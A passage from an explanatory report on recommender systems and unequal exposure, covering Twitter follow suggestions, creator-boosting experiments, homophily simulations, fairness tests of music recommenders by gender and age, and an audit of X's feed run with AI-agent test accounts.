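For people with few contacts, the peak may not be at ten mutual connections. Two members with 30 connections each and 10 in common have a tie strength of 10/48 = 0.21. If they had 500 connections each, the same 10 would give 10/988 = 0.01. The first pair share a third of their connections and probably hear about the same jobs, while the second pair may belong to almost entirely different social circles. LinkedIn could check this by estimating the peak separately for small and large networks.

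### Who gains followers from suggestions

On Twitter, people who appear in suggestions can gain followers without following anyone back. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, studied the launch of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, which began on 30 July 2010 and reached all users within about a week. Users created an average of 7.7 million new follows a day in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after the rollout.

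Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before. The number of new followers rose by roughly 15% for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and by about 50% for those with 100,000 or more. The share of new follows that went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers increased from 25% to 29%. Together with the daily totals, this implies that these accounts received nearly half of the additional follows.

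How far the launch favoured popular accounts depends on the measure. Before it, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3% a day and those with over a million by about 0.1%. Here is what the increases mean for two typical accounts:

| | 500 followers | 1 million followers |
|---|---|---|
| New followers per day before the launch | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| Increase after the launch | 15% | 50% |
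| Extra followers over four weeks | 6 | 14,000 |
| Extra followers as a share of existing ones | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The large account gained far more in absolute terms and relative to its earlier growth, but about the same relative to its size. Before the launch, small accounts were catching up because they grew three times as fast in percentage terms. Afterwards they grew only about 2.3 times as fast, so the recommender slowed the catching-up but did not reverse it.

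The study compares two periods rather than two randomised groups, so anything else that changed in August 2010 could have affected the result. Su and colleagues found no other major product launch at the time, and the jump in follows was sudden. Some of the extra follows would probably have happened later anyway. The comparison also cannot show how the feature affected newcomers or people with no followers, because it leaves out anyone who had joined in the 30 days before the launch, and people in its lowest follower group had between one and nine followers.

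Su and colleagues summarise an IBM experiment that supports the main finding. IBM gave groups of about 600 employees different recommenders on its internal social network, and the one that suggested friends of friends disproportionately benefited popular people.

### Why suggestions follow popularity

Twitter's feature relied on friend-of-friend suggestions, as most such systems do. Su and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two steps:

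1. The software picks at random one of the accounts that the user follows.
2. It picks at random one of the accounts that this account follows, and suggests it to the user.

A person can be suggested only through someone who already follows them, so people with more followers should be suggested more often.

The exact relationship is simple if the network is wired at random. Suppose it contains L follows in total. Each follow ends at somebody, so there are L endings, and a person j with dⱼ followers has dⱼ of them. Step 2 travels along one follow, which is equally likely to have any of the L endings. The chance that it ends at j is therefore about

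dⱼ / L,

whoever is receiving the suggestion. In a network with 1,000 follows, someone with 30 followers appears in about 3% of suggestions and someone with 3 followers in about 0.3%.

Su and colleagues prove a slightly more precise result. For a user i, the chance of a suggestion naming j is (dⱼ/L) × (1 − ε), where

ε = (followers of i / accounts i follows) / (L − 1).

The correction allows for the walk returning to the user it started from. It is normally tiny in a large network.

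Here is a small network in which each of six people receives one suggestion:

| Person | Follows | Number of followers | Expected suggestions naming this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cleo, Dan | 2 | 1.25 |
| Ben | Cleo | 1 | 0.75 |
| Cleo | Eva, Finn | 2 | 1.25 |
| Dan | Eva | 1 | 0.75 |
| Eva | Ana, Ben | 2 | 1.25 |
| Finn | Ana | 1 | 0.75 |

Only Ana and Ben can receive a suggestion to follow Eva. Half the time, Ana's suggestion goes through Cleo, who leads to Eva or Finn with equal probability. The other half of the time, it goes through Dan, who always leads to Eva. Ana's chance of seeing Eva's name is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Ben's suggestion always goes through Cleo, so his chance is 1/2. Eva's expected number of suggestions is the sum of the two, 1.25.

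The network has nine follows, so the formula dⱼ/L predicts 6 × 2/9 = 1.33 suggestions for people with two followers and 0.67 for people with one. The actual figures are a little closer together because this network isn't random. If everyone received one suggestion for each account they follow, the totals would be exactly 2 and 1.

How often a person is suggested also depends on who their followers are. A follower who has many followers and follows few accounts gets that person suggested far more often than a follower with no audience does. Someone with one famous follower may appear in more suggestions than someone with ten obscure ones.

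On Twitter in October 2015, the number of suggestions per follower differed by at most a factor of two between small and very large accounts. The most popular accounts had the fewest suggestions per follower, probably because Twitter had adjusted its algorithm to increase diversity.

If accounts were suggested in proportion to their follower counts and users accepted the suggestions equally often, the suggestions would add the same percentage to everyone's followers. Suppose they added 0.05% a day. An account that had been growing by 0.3% a day would then grow by 0.35%, or 17% faster, and one that had been growing by 0.1% would grow by 0.15%, or 50% faster. These figures are close to what happened at the launch, so the slow natural growth of very popular accounts could explain most of their larger percentage increase in growth.

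Su and colleagues propose a second cause. Users were more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion when it was for one of the most popular accounts, perhaps because they recognised the name. But this figure also comes from 2015, so it is uncertain how much this behaviour contributed to the 2010 result.

### Giving some posts extra views

A platform could try to help less popular people by showing their posts more often. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes an experiment in which Twitter gave extra views to users chosen at random. The experiment involved 4.9 million people who posted during two weeks in September 2021. For a third of them, Twitter multiplied the ranking score of every post by 16. The users did not know about this and saw only the likes, reposts and replies they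 received.

| Likes, reposts and replies received in two weeks | Normal ranking | Boosted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 269 | 724 |
| Lower quartile | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 8 | 8 |
| Upper quartile | 40 | 46 |

The mean nearly tripled while the median stayed at 8, so most of the extra attention must have gone to a small minority of boosted users. A higher score does little for someone whose posts are candidates for only a few feeds. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that people with many followers and people who post a lot had more to gain from the same multiplier.

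In the following two weeks, boosted users spent about six minutes longer on Twitter than the others, an increase of 1%. Dividing this by the average number of extra responses gives 0.8 seconds per extra like, repost or reply. The study's main method, which allows for differences between users, gives an average of 8.4 seconds. The first figure gives most weight to users who received thousands of extra responses, and it is probably lower because one more like means less to them than to someone who usually gets eight.

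The method also predicts how strongly each user responds. For the top 1%, one extra response added an average of 2.4 minutes over two weeks, compared with about 7 seconds for everyone else. These are medians for the two groups before the experiment:

| | Most responsive 1% | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 127 | 98 |
| Accounts followed | 222 | 180 |
| Age of account | 5.5 years | 3.6 years |
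| Days active in two weeks | 13 | 14 |

The most responsive users were therefore slightly better connected than the rest, but this does not mean their followers made them responsive. In the model that predicts response from all traits together, the number of followers has a small negative coefficient and the number of active followers a small positive one. Visiting infrequently mattered more. Mummalaneni and colleagues describe the typical strong responder as a long-standing user who no longer visits regularly.

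Twitter could not have given everyone this benefit, because multiplying every score by 16 would leave the order of posts unchanged and nobody would gain views. The experiment boosted only about 0.8% of active users, so other authors each lost too few views to notice. Permanently boosting all users with few followers would shift a large amount of attention to them from other users, and each boosted user would gain less than in the experiment.

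### Small creators and their viewers

Such a transfer also affects viewers. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) reports two experiments on a large Asian short-video platform. It defines small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of creators there.

In December 2022 the platform removed half of small creators' videos from the pool it could recommend to 4.5 million viewers, while 9.1 million others kept the full pool. Viewers with the reduced pool watched for 0.33% longer (z = 2.2), or about 19 seconds a day for someone who normally watches for 95 minutes. A likely reason is that only 16% of views of small creators' videos lasted for at least 90% of the video, compared with 36% for other creators.

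The interests of viewers and small creators therefore conflict, at least on this measure. A platform that ranks videos only to increase viewing time has a reason to hide the work of most of its creators, even though each viewer gains very little. The experiment did not measure what those creators would lose if the platform did this for everyone.

Hu and colleagues report that very active viewers, who account for 42% of viewing time, watched less when the platform removed the videos. They suggest that these viewers value variety, and small creators do cover a wider range of topics. However, the evidence that active viewers watched less is weak. Their viewing fell by about 0.1%, which is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The effect on them differed from the effect on other viewers by just over two standard errors.

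The other experiment, in March 2022, gave randomly chosen small creators a higher weight in the ranking for two weeks. Their exposure rose by 266%, and they gained 290% more new followers than small creators without the boost. New followers rose roughly as much as exposure, which suggests that viewers were about as willing as before to follow these creators once they saw them. The boosted creators also made 5.9% more videos, and quality did not fall.

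Small creators who were already more popular than other small creators gained more. An equal boost may therefore widen gaps within the group it is meant to help, as it seems to have done on Twitter.

Showing viewers fewer videos by stars can also lead them to post more of their own. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, report an experiment on a video platform in January 2021. For a tenth of users, the platform stopped recommending a random selection of its most popular creators, fewer than 0.05% of all creators. These users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos. Zeng and colleagues argue that seeing mostly stars makes people think the competition is too strong to bother posting.

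Removing this tiny group of stars changed viewing time four times as much as removing half of small creators' videos did, although the experiments may not be directly comparable. Zeng and colleagues used their results to model how people divide their time between watching and posting. In the model, showing somewhat less popular creators is often better for the platform, because the extra videos can be worth more than the lost viewing. So the platform's interests may be closer to those of small creators than viewing time alone suggests. How close depends on how much the platform values a new video.

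### Popularity ranking and the follower graph

Popularity can concentrate attention on a few creators without favouring those with many contacts. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues separated the two effects in a simulation, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (July 2026). Their 1,000 artificial users posted, commented and reacted for 60 simulated days. In some runs, the feed drew on all recent posts, while in others it filled 60% of its places with posts from accounts the user followed. The researchers ran each version on a network with a few highly connected hubs and on a random network in which most users had similar numbers of contacts.

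The table shows the Gini coefficient for creators' exposure, which is 0 if every creator appears equally often and close to 1 if a single creator gets nearly all the exposure.

| Feed | Creators shown at least once | Gini, network with hubs | Gini, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, newest first | 100% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| All posts, most popular first | 51% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mostly followed accounts, newest first | 100% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
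| Mostly followed accounts, most popular first | 100% | 0.72 | 0.43 |

In the network with hubs, ranking by popularity produced almost the same inequality whether the feed drew on all posts or mainly on followed accounts, but different creators benefited. With all posts, it was those who happened to collect reactions early, regardless of how many contacts they had. With mainly followed accounts, creators with fewer than 30 contacts gained almost nothing compared with the newest-first version. Gains rose steeply above about 50 contacts, and the best-connected creators appeared roughly 10,000 more times.

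Popularity ranking favours well-connected creators because a post by someone with 200 contacts is a candidate for many more feeds than a post by someone with 10, so it has more chances to collect the early reactions that the ranking rewards. A feed that combined popularity with recency, shared interests and other signals favoured them much less (Gini 0.42).

The simulated users reacted to posts at random, so no creator was better than another or suited a particular audience. On a real platform, a feed that ignores who follows whom could still favour well-connected people indirectly, because their followers may give them early likes through other channels, such as notifications or profile pages. In the simulation, half of all creators became invisible when the feed ranked all posts by popularity, so ignoring connections does not necessarily make exposure more equal.

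### How like-with-like ties affect women and minorities

A person's position in a network also depends on which groups follow one another. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, modelled this with a majority and a minority. In their model, the chance that person i follows person j is proportional to

hᵢⱼ × (followers of j).

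The factor h measures homophily, the preference for one's own group. If majority members have h = 0.8, they give other majority members a weight of 0.8 and minority members a weight of 0.2. A value of 0.5 means no preference, and a value below 0.5 means a preference for the other group.

Suppose a platform has 80 majority members and 20 minority members, all equally popular to begin with, and each of them follows one more person. If both groups have h = 0.8, the chance that a majority member chooses someone from the minority is

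(20 × 0.2) / (20 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.8) = 5.9%.

By the same calculation, minority members choose one another 50% of the time. The minority therefore receives 80 × 0.059 + 20 × 0.5 = 14.7 of the 100 new follows, although it makes up 20% of users. Both groups prefer their own members equally strongly, but the larger group makes more of the follows. To receive 20 follows, the minority would need an h of about 0.93 if the majority's h stayed the same.

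Popular people attract more followers in this model, so an early gap in follower counts tends to grow. Friend-of-friend suggestions can widen it further, because minority members' followers are more likely to have small audiences themselves.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues generated many such networks and ranked their members with a version of Who to Follow and with PageRank, which scores people by how often a random walk along follow links reaches them. When the majority preferred its own group, the minority usually had less than its share of the top ranks. When the majority had no preference, the minority's share tended to match its size, and when the majority preferred the other group, the minority had more than its share. A minority that was scarce in the top 5% often remained scarce even in the top 80%.

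These models apply most directly to women where men outnumber them, as in some professions. When the two groups were equal in size and homophily, the rankings were fair. A gap between women and men on an evenly divided platform would therefore need another cause, such as men preferring to follow men more strongly than women prefer to follow women.

### Feedback from repeated suggestions

Suggestions also change the network that the software uses to make its next suggestions. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) simulated this loop with five algorithms, including PageRank and Who to Follow. Each network had 1,000 people, typically with a 30% minority. In every round, each person accepted the top suggestion and dropped one existing follow at random. After 30 rounds, four of the algorithms had concentrated followers on fewer people. Only Node2Vec, which recommends people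 with similar positions in the network, spread followers more evenly.

Ferrara and colleagues found that the algorithms could reduce the minority's share of the top positions even though none of them used group membership, especially when both groups preferred to follow the other one. Espín-Noboa and colleagues found minorities over-represented in such networks, but they measured the minority's share of the top ranks at one moment, while Ferrara and colleagues measured how it changed. The two findings are compatible because a minority that starts out over-represented can lose some of its share and still be well represented.

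Ferrara and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings. Ana-Andreea Stoica and co-authors studied how suggestions can contribute to a "glass ceiling" in social networks, an unseen barrier to reaching the top. In a simulation by Francesco Fabbri and co-authors, the minority's homophily affected how fast the gap in exposure grew, and the minority's relative size affected how large it became. Ferrara and colleagues also cite a study of real Twitter users, which found that accounts perceived as women's faced obstacles to equal visibility. That finding concerns the platform as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the recommender.

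A feed can disadvantage a minority even if minority and majority members are equally interested in the platform's main subject. In *Authenticity and exclusion*, Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024) simulated a platform for researchers, using parts of Twitter's published algorithm. The two groups cared equally about professional posts but differed in their other interests, such as music or sport. Majority members therefore engaged less with minority members' posts about those other interests. The algorithm treated this as a sign of low interest in the author and also showed majority members fewer of that author's professional posts. Minority members whose interests resembled the majority's were more visible, which gives other minority members an incentive to hide what they like.

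Simulations like these can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a gap, but not how large the gap is on any real platform or whether other forces outweigh it. The researchers choose the strength of homophily, the share of suggestions that people accept and how ties change over time. For example, everyone accepts every top suggestion in the model by Ferrara and colleagues, while nobody ever follows anyone new in the one by Akpinar and Fazelpour. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many share assumptions about how people form ties.

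A platform could measure the immediate effect by randomly assigning users to two versions of its suggestions, then comparing how often each version recommends women, older people or members with few followers, and how many new followers each group gains from it. Ordinary experiments already produce the necessary data, but analysts usually report results only for the people who see the suggestions. Measuring slower effects, such as a small early gap that grows over several years, would require keeping whole clusters of users on different versions for much longer than companies normally do.

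## Evidence without randomised users: logged-data tests and test accounts

Few platforms let outsiders run experiments on their users, so independent researchers often use one of two other methods. In a logged-data test, they compare a recommender's predictions with records of what people did in the past, without showing users any recommendations. In a test-account audit, they create accounts that differ in one trait, such as stated age, and compare what the platform shows each account.

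### How a logged-data test works

Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, tested six algorithms on records from Last.fm, a service that logs the music its users play. They followed these steps:

1. They trained each algorithm on the full histories of 60% of the listeners and used another 20% to tune its settings.
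2. For each of the remaining listeners, they hid a random fifth of the tracks the person had played and gave the algorithm the rest.
3. The algorithm ranked other tracks for that person. A track in the top ten counted as a hit if it was one of the hidden ones.
4. They scored each person's list and averaged the scores for women and for men. They then rotated the groups until every listener had been tested once.

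The usual score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for hits near the top of the list. For a list of K items,

DCG = Σ rel(i) / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to K

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

Here rel(i) is 1 if the item in position i is a hit and 0 if not. A hit in first place earns 1 point, one in second place 0.63 and one in third place 0.5. Suppose a listener has two hidden tracks and the algorithm recommends three:

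| Order of the three items | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, hit, miss | 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 | 1 |
| Hit, miss, hit | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Miss, hit, hit | 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13 | 0.69 |

### Early results for films and music

*The Demographics of Cool* (Ekstrand and Pera, 2017), an early and short conference paper comparing groups, found that several algorithms were more accurate for the dominant groups of users. A fuller study, *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018), tested film and music recommenders and found differences in accuracy between demographic groups in both. The larger group often got more accurate recommendations, but not always, so a group's size alone does not predict how well an algorithm will serve it.

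Neophytou and colleagues repeated and extended these tests in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021). Recommendations were less accurate for women than for men, and accuracy fell steadily with age. The best predictor of accuracy, however, was how much a person had used the service, and usage also varied between groups.

Melchiorre and colleagues then looked at gender in more detail, in a sample where 22% of the listeners were women. They tested six algorithms. ItemKNN and SLIM recommend tracks similar to those a person has played, ALS and BPR represent each listener and track as a list of numbers, and MultiVAE is a neural network. The sixth recommends the same popular tracks to everyone. The last column shows the gap after the researchers copied women's histories in the training data until women supplied as much of it as men.

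| Algorithm | Men's NDCG | Women's NDCG | Gap | Gap after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.378 | 0.315 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| ItemKNN | 0.313 | 0.259 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| ALS | 0.251 | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| MultiVAE | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| BPR | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Most popular tracks | 0.045 | 0.049 | −0.004 | −0.007 |

All five personalised algorithms were significantly more accurate for men. Melchiorre and colleagues point out that the more accurate an algorithm was overall, the larger its gap between men and women. This pattern is weaker in relative terms, because women's scores were 17% to 18% below men's with each of the three most accurate algorithms. SLIM had the largest gap but also gave women their best score. Switching from SLIM to BPR would narrow the gap but cut women's score from 0.315 to 0.117.

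Rebalancing hardly narrowed the gap and did not help women. Their score fell slightly with every personalised algorithm, and where the gap shrank, it was because men's score fell more. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Rebalancing probably failed because copying a woman's history three or four times gives it more weight but adds no new information about what women listen to.

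Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, used the same collection of records to study popularity bias. They defined a track's popularity as its total number of plays. For each listener, they compared the median popularity of the tracks in the person's history with that of an equally long list of recommendations. A positive figure means that the recommendations were more popular than the history:

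| Algorithm | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM | +87% | +104% |
| ItemKNN | +10% | +3% |
| ALS | +344% | +310% |
| Neural network | +793% | +716% |
| BPR | +4% | −6% |
| Most popular tracks | +1,257% | +859% |

Most of the algorithms pushed women further towards popular music than men, but the most accurate one, SLIM, did the opposite. An algorithm can also be accurate without much popularity bias. ItemKNN was much more accurate than the neural network, and its recommendations were only slightly more popular than what people already played.

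The way Lesota and colleagues measured the difference between women and men may explain part of it. Women had played 101 different tracks on average and men 153, so women got shorter recommendation lists. When an algorithm recommends the most popular tracks, a list of 101 has a higher median popularity than a list of 153, because the longer list adds less popular tracks. The last row of the table could therefore show a gap even if women's and men's histories were equally mainstream.

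Another measure compares the whole spread of track popularity in a user's history with that in the recommendations. It showed a larger mismatch for women with all seven algorithms in the study. One of the seven picks tracks at random, so it cannot treat women and men differently. At least some of the difference between women and men must therefore come from the histories or the length of the lists.

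### Popular taste and short histories

Popularity bias can put a smaller group at a disadvantage even if its members agree with each other as much as the majority do. For example, on a service where 22% of users are women, a track played by 40% of women and 5% of men would have reached 0.22 × 40 + 0.78 × 5 = 12.7% of all users. A track played by 40% of men and 5% of women would have reached 32.3%. An algorithm that favours popular items will recommend the second track much more often, even though it is no more popular among men than the first is among women.

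Melchiorre and colleagues describe earlier work by Lin and co-authors on film recommendations. Algorithms that rely on similar users or items pushed everyone's recommendations towards the kind of film that men, the larger group, preferred. Some other algorithms weakened these preferences instead.

The music recommendations were less accurate for women, but this doesn't seem to be because women's listening was less mainstream than men's. When everyone received the same popular tracks, the recommendations were slightly more accurate for women than for men.

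Women's shorter histories are a more likely cause. With a fifth of the tracks hidden, an algorithm has about 81 tracks from which to learn the average woman's taste and 122 for the average man's. Short histories also make the test harder, because the algorithm has only about 20 hidden tracks to find for the average woman, compared with about 31 for the average man. If every hidden track has a 10% chance of reaching the top ten, the man's list has about three hits and the woman's has two. The best possible list has ten hits for both, so his score is about 50% higher.

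The real gap with SLIM was smaller, with men scoring 20% higher than women. The example is rough because listeners vary widely around the averages, and a person with fewer than 50 tracks has fewer than ten hidden ones. Still, the gap could largely reflect how much people listened. Researchers could test this by comparing women and men with the same number of tracks. That comparison would also show whether rebalancing failed because it changed the training data but left each woman's own history as short as before.

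### Recommendations for children

Recent work has extended these tests to children, who supply only a small part of most datasets. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, used records of film ratings, book ratings and music listening. They compared children with the age group that supplied most of the data (18 to 49 for films and books, 17 to 29 for music) and with older users. They also retrained each algorithm on children's data alone. These are the NDCG scores for one of their two personalised algorithms:

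| | Children | Main age group | Older users | Children, trained on children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.302 | 0.197 |
| Books | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Music | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.033 |

Children got less accurate film recommendations than the main age group but more accurate music recommendations. For books, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Scores cannot be compared across rows, because the datasets differ in size and in how many items people consumed.

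Ungruh and colleagues suggest that popularity explains the reversal. In the music data, children listened repeatedly to a fairly small set of popular tracks. In the film and book data, they chose less popular titles than the main age group did. An algorithm biased towards popular items would therefore suit children's taste in music better than their taste in films.

In the music data, a long listening history did not guarantee accurate recommendations. Older listeners played more different tracks a year than children did (an average of 1,815, compared with 1,244), but their recommendations were the least accurate. The tracks they played were also the least popular. Short histories may therefore explain much of the gap between women and men on Last.fm without explaining the gap between age groups.

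Training on children's data alone made recommendations for children less accurate in all three rows, probably mainly because there was too little data. There were only 218 children to learn from for films and 266 for books. The drop in accuracy was smallest for music, which had 1,878. Adults' data may pull recommendations away from what children like, but it also contains a lot of useful information about which items go together.

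Recommendations can also be accurate but match a user's usual mix of genres poorly. For books, Ungruh and colleagues compared the genre mix in each person's history with that in their recommendations. The mismatch was largest for children, even though the algorithm found the books hidden from it at least as well for children as for adults.

Two groups can also have equal averages despite large differences within them. Offline fairness tests have started to address this. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) includes a measure of fairness to individuals that considers both how similar users are and how much the quality of their recommendations differs. Under such a measure, two women with nearly the same history should get equally good recommendations, whatever the averages for women and men.

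### Accuracy gaps and causal effects

A gap in accuracy does not show that a recommender helps one group more than another, because nobody in a logged-data test receives its recommendations.

The test also counts a recommendation as a miss if the person never came across the item. Suppose a listener would enjoy a famous song and an obscure one equally, but had an 80% chance of hearing the first and a 5% chance of hearing the second. The famous song is 16 times as likely to be in her history, so an algorithm that recommends it will usually score better. The obscure song may well be the more useful recommendation, because she probably doesn't know it. Ekstrand and colleagues describe popularity bias as a known deficiency of both recommenders and the way researchers evaluate them. People with unusual tastes may be getting better recommendations than the test scores suggest.

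Groups also differ in how predictable they are. Someone who plays every album by a few bands is easy to predict, but may gain little from a recommendation for another album by one of those bands. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts 30 of 100 choices in one group and 20 of 100 in another. If the first group would have found 25 of its 30 items anyway and the second only 5 of its 20, the recommender adds 5 items for the first group and 15 for the second, so the group with less accurate recommendations gains three times as much.

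Alibaba's newer customers may be a real example. A logged-data test would probably have shown that the algorithm was least accurate for them, but they lost the most when it stopped using personal data.

Past behaviour also reflects whatever recommender the service used at the time. The records cover only people who stayed long enough to leave a usable history, a limitation that Neophytou and colleagues discuss. If older people who got poor recommendations tended to leave, the remaining older users are those the service suited, so the test understates the age gap.

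### AI agents as test users on X

Test-account audits measure what a live platform shows people. Older audits often gave each account a fixed script. If a "young woman" account watches make-up videos and a "young man" account watches football, their feeds will differ, but the researchers cannot tell whether the platform responded to the profiles or to the viewing.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separated the two on X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran their accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

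1. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, home city and political outlook, based on census and survey data.
2. They planned 80 accounts for each persona. A quarter had a profile that matched the persona. The others differed from it in one respect: the date of birth, a display name that suggested another gender, or the location that X could infer from the internet address.
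3. A language model, GPT-4o, read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. It had the same instructions for every account of a persona, whatever the profile showed.
4. Each day, the accounts had four sessions on the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and four on the "Following" feed, which shows the newest posts first.

The outcome, Y, was the share of posts of a certain kind in the For You feed minus their share in the Following feed. For each persona p, the effect of changing the profile from s₀ to s₁ is

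E[Y | s₁, p] − E[Y | s₀, p].

Because the researchers randomised what each profile showed, the formula gives the causal effect of the profile when the agent's rules of behaviour are held constant. This effect includes later consequences, such as the agent liking different posts because its first page was different.

The researchers set up 826 of the 1,120 planned accounts. They estimated the average effects of age, gender and location on six kinds of content. Two of the 18 estimates were statistically significant, and neither was for gender.

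An older stated age increased the extra toxic content in the For You feed by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.02 to 1.58). The p-value was 0.031, or 0.033 without adjusting for factors such as the time of day. A more urban location reduced polarising content by 1.6 points (p = 0.024). Neither result remained statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the 18 tests.

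These results do not rule out a gender effect on X. For political posts, the 95% interval for the effect of a male profile runs from −1.45 to +3.25 points. The upper end is more than half the difference between the two feeds, since the For You feed contained about 5.4 points more political content than the Following feed.

Opposite effects on different personas could also cancel out in the averages. When Morosini and colleagues estimated the effects separately for each persona, 26 of 252 were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. For all six kinds of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the profiles had no effect on any persona.

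This finding needs confirmation. Each estimate compares two groups of only about 15 accounts, and joint tests of many effects can reject the null hypothesis too often when groups are this small. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory. The finding could be checked by shuffling the profile labels within each persona thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled data produced results at least as strong.

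Political outlook was associated with much larger differences. For accounts with left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed, while accounts with right-leaning personas saw no significant difference. But the researchers randomised the profiles and not political outlook, and 14 personas are too few to rule out other explanations.

The agents also behaved unlike most people. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw and followed only 13 new authors across more than 240,000 posts. All the accounts were new, so X may have relied on their profiles more than it would for established users. It is unclear whether X infers gender from display names. If it doesn't, any effect in the gender test would have been due to chance.

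Morosini and colleagues mention earlier audits of TikTok and YouTube by Boeker and Urman and by Srba and co-authors, which used scripted accounts. The method Morosini and colleagues used on X would also work on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, but their results would not necessarily carry over.

### Changing gender on LinkedIn

In 2025, many women on LinkedIn informally ran such an audit on themselves. According to The Independent, the trend began with the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who asked two men to post the same content as they did. Gallop had become suspicious after the reach of her posts suddenly dropped (Business Report, 2025). In August, LinkedIn's vice president of engineering had written that the company had recently begun using large language models in the systems that distribute posts.

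Other women then changed the gender on their profiles and reported large increases in impressions, the number of times LinkedIn showed their posts. Marilynn Joyner's rose by 238% within a day, according to TechCrunch's *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*. Chelsea Ranger told Sifted that hers rose by 914% in two weeks, although she had kept her name, pronouns and photograph. A reporter for the news agency AFP also saw her reach jump from the week before, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Women don fake mustaches in LinkedIn 'gender bias' fight* (2025). But some women saw little change, according to SheThePeople's *Why Are Many Women Changing Their LinkedIn Profiles To Appear Male?*.

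LinkedIn replied that its algorithm does not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. In a statement quoted in Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn are changing their account to 'male'*, the company added that its staff had tested some of the posts. Engagement with the posts differed, but LinkedIn found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution.

The women's results cannot show whether the gender setting affects reach, because reach varies so much from week to week. Suppose the setting has no effect, and a typical user's weekly reach varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 on a natural logarithmic scale. About one user in five would then see her reach at least triple from one week to the next, and one in twenty would see it rise at least tenfold. If hundreds of women tried the switch, dozens would see a large increase by chance, and those who didn't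 would have less reason to post about it.

Timing adds to the problem because people are most likely to try the switch after a bad spell, when their reach would probably have recovered anyway. A post about the experiment may also attract unusual attention. Some women changed several things at once, including their names and photographs, or asked an AI model to rewrite their profiles in a more masculine style. Ranger's test had less of this last problem, but it still only compares one person's experience before and after the switch.

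The original comparison with two men avoided the timing problem because everyone posted the same content. But the four people had different followers and histories on LinkedIn, and either could have affected how many people saw a post.

LinkedIn's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because a system that never uses gender can still give women less reach. This can happen if it favours topics or writing styles more common among men, or if users respond more to men's posts and the algorithm promotes whatever gets a response. In a study of job advertisements that Melchiorre and colleagues describe, an advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached more men because showing it to young women cost more. LinkedIn's tests may be sound, but outsiders would need the data and methods to judge them.

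A group of women could volunteer to run a much better test. Each week, each woman would toss a coin to decide whether her profile said "male" or "female", and change nothing else. If reach varied as much as above, about 26 weeks of data (for example, 13 women for two weeks each) would give an 80% chance of detecting a true tripling. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 940 weeks of data (for example, 94 women for ten weeks each). The volunteers would need to agree in advance to report every result. They might also need periods longer than a week if the algorithm reacts slowly to a changed profile.

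Even this would test only the effect of the gender setting. Changing the names and photographs too would also measure how other users respond, which could affect a woman's actual reach more than the setting does.

### What field experiments leave open

Logged-data tests let researchers test algorithms that no platform would launch. Ungruh and colleagues trained a recommender on children's data alone and found that it worked badly, but no child received its recommendations. Outsiders can also compare many algorithms on the same histories and check one another's work, as long as the data remain available. The dataset that Melchiorre and colleagues released has since been withdrawn, so Ungruh and colleagues could not use it to reproduce an earlier study of children's music.

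Researchers can change a test account's stated age while keeping its past behaviour and responses the same, which is usually impossible in an experiment on real users. They can also record everything shown on the screen, including toxic posts, whereas platforms often report only clicks and viewing time in their published trials.

They can also do this without the platform's permission. X has published much of its ranking code, but Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify how the system behaves without the trained model and the data it runs on. The researchers suggest that platforms could use the same kind of agents to test how a new algorithm treats different users before releasing it to real people.

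## When unequal benefit counts as unfair

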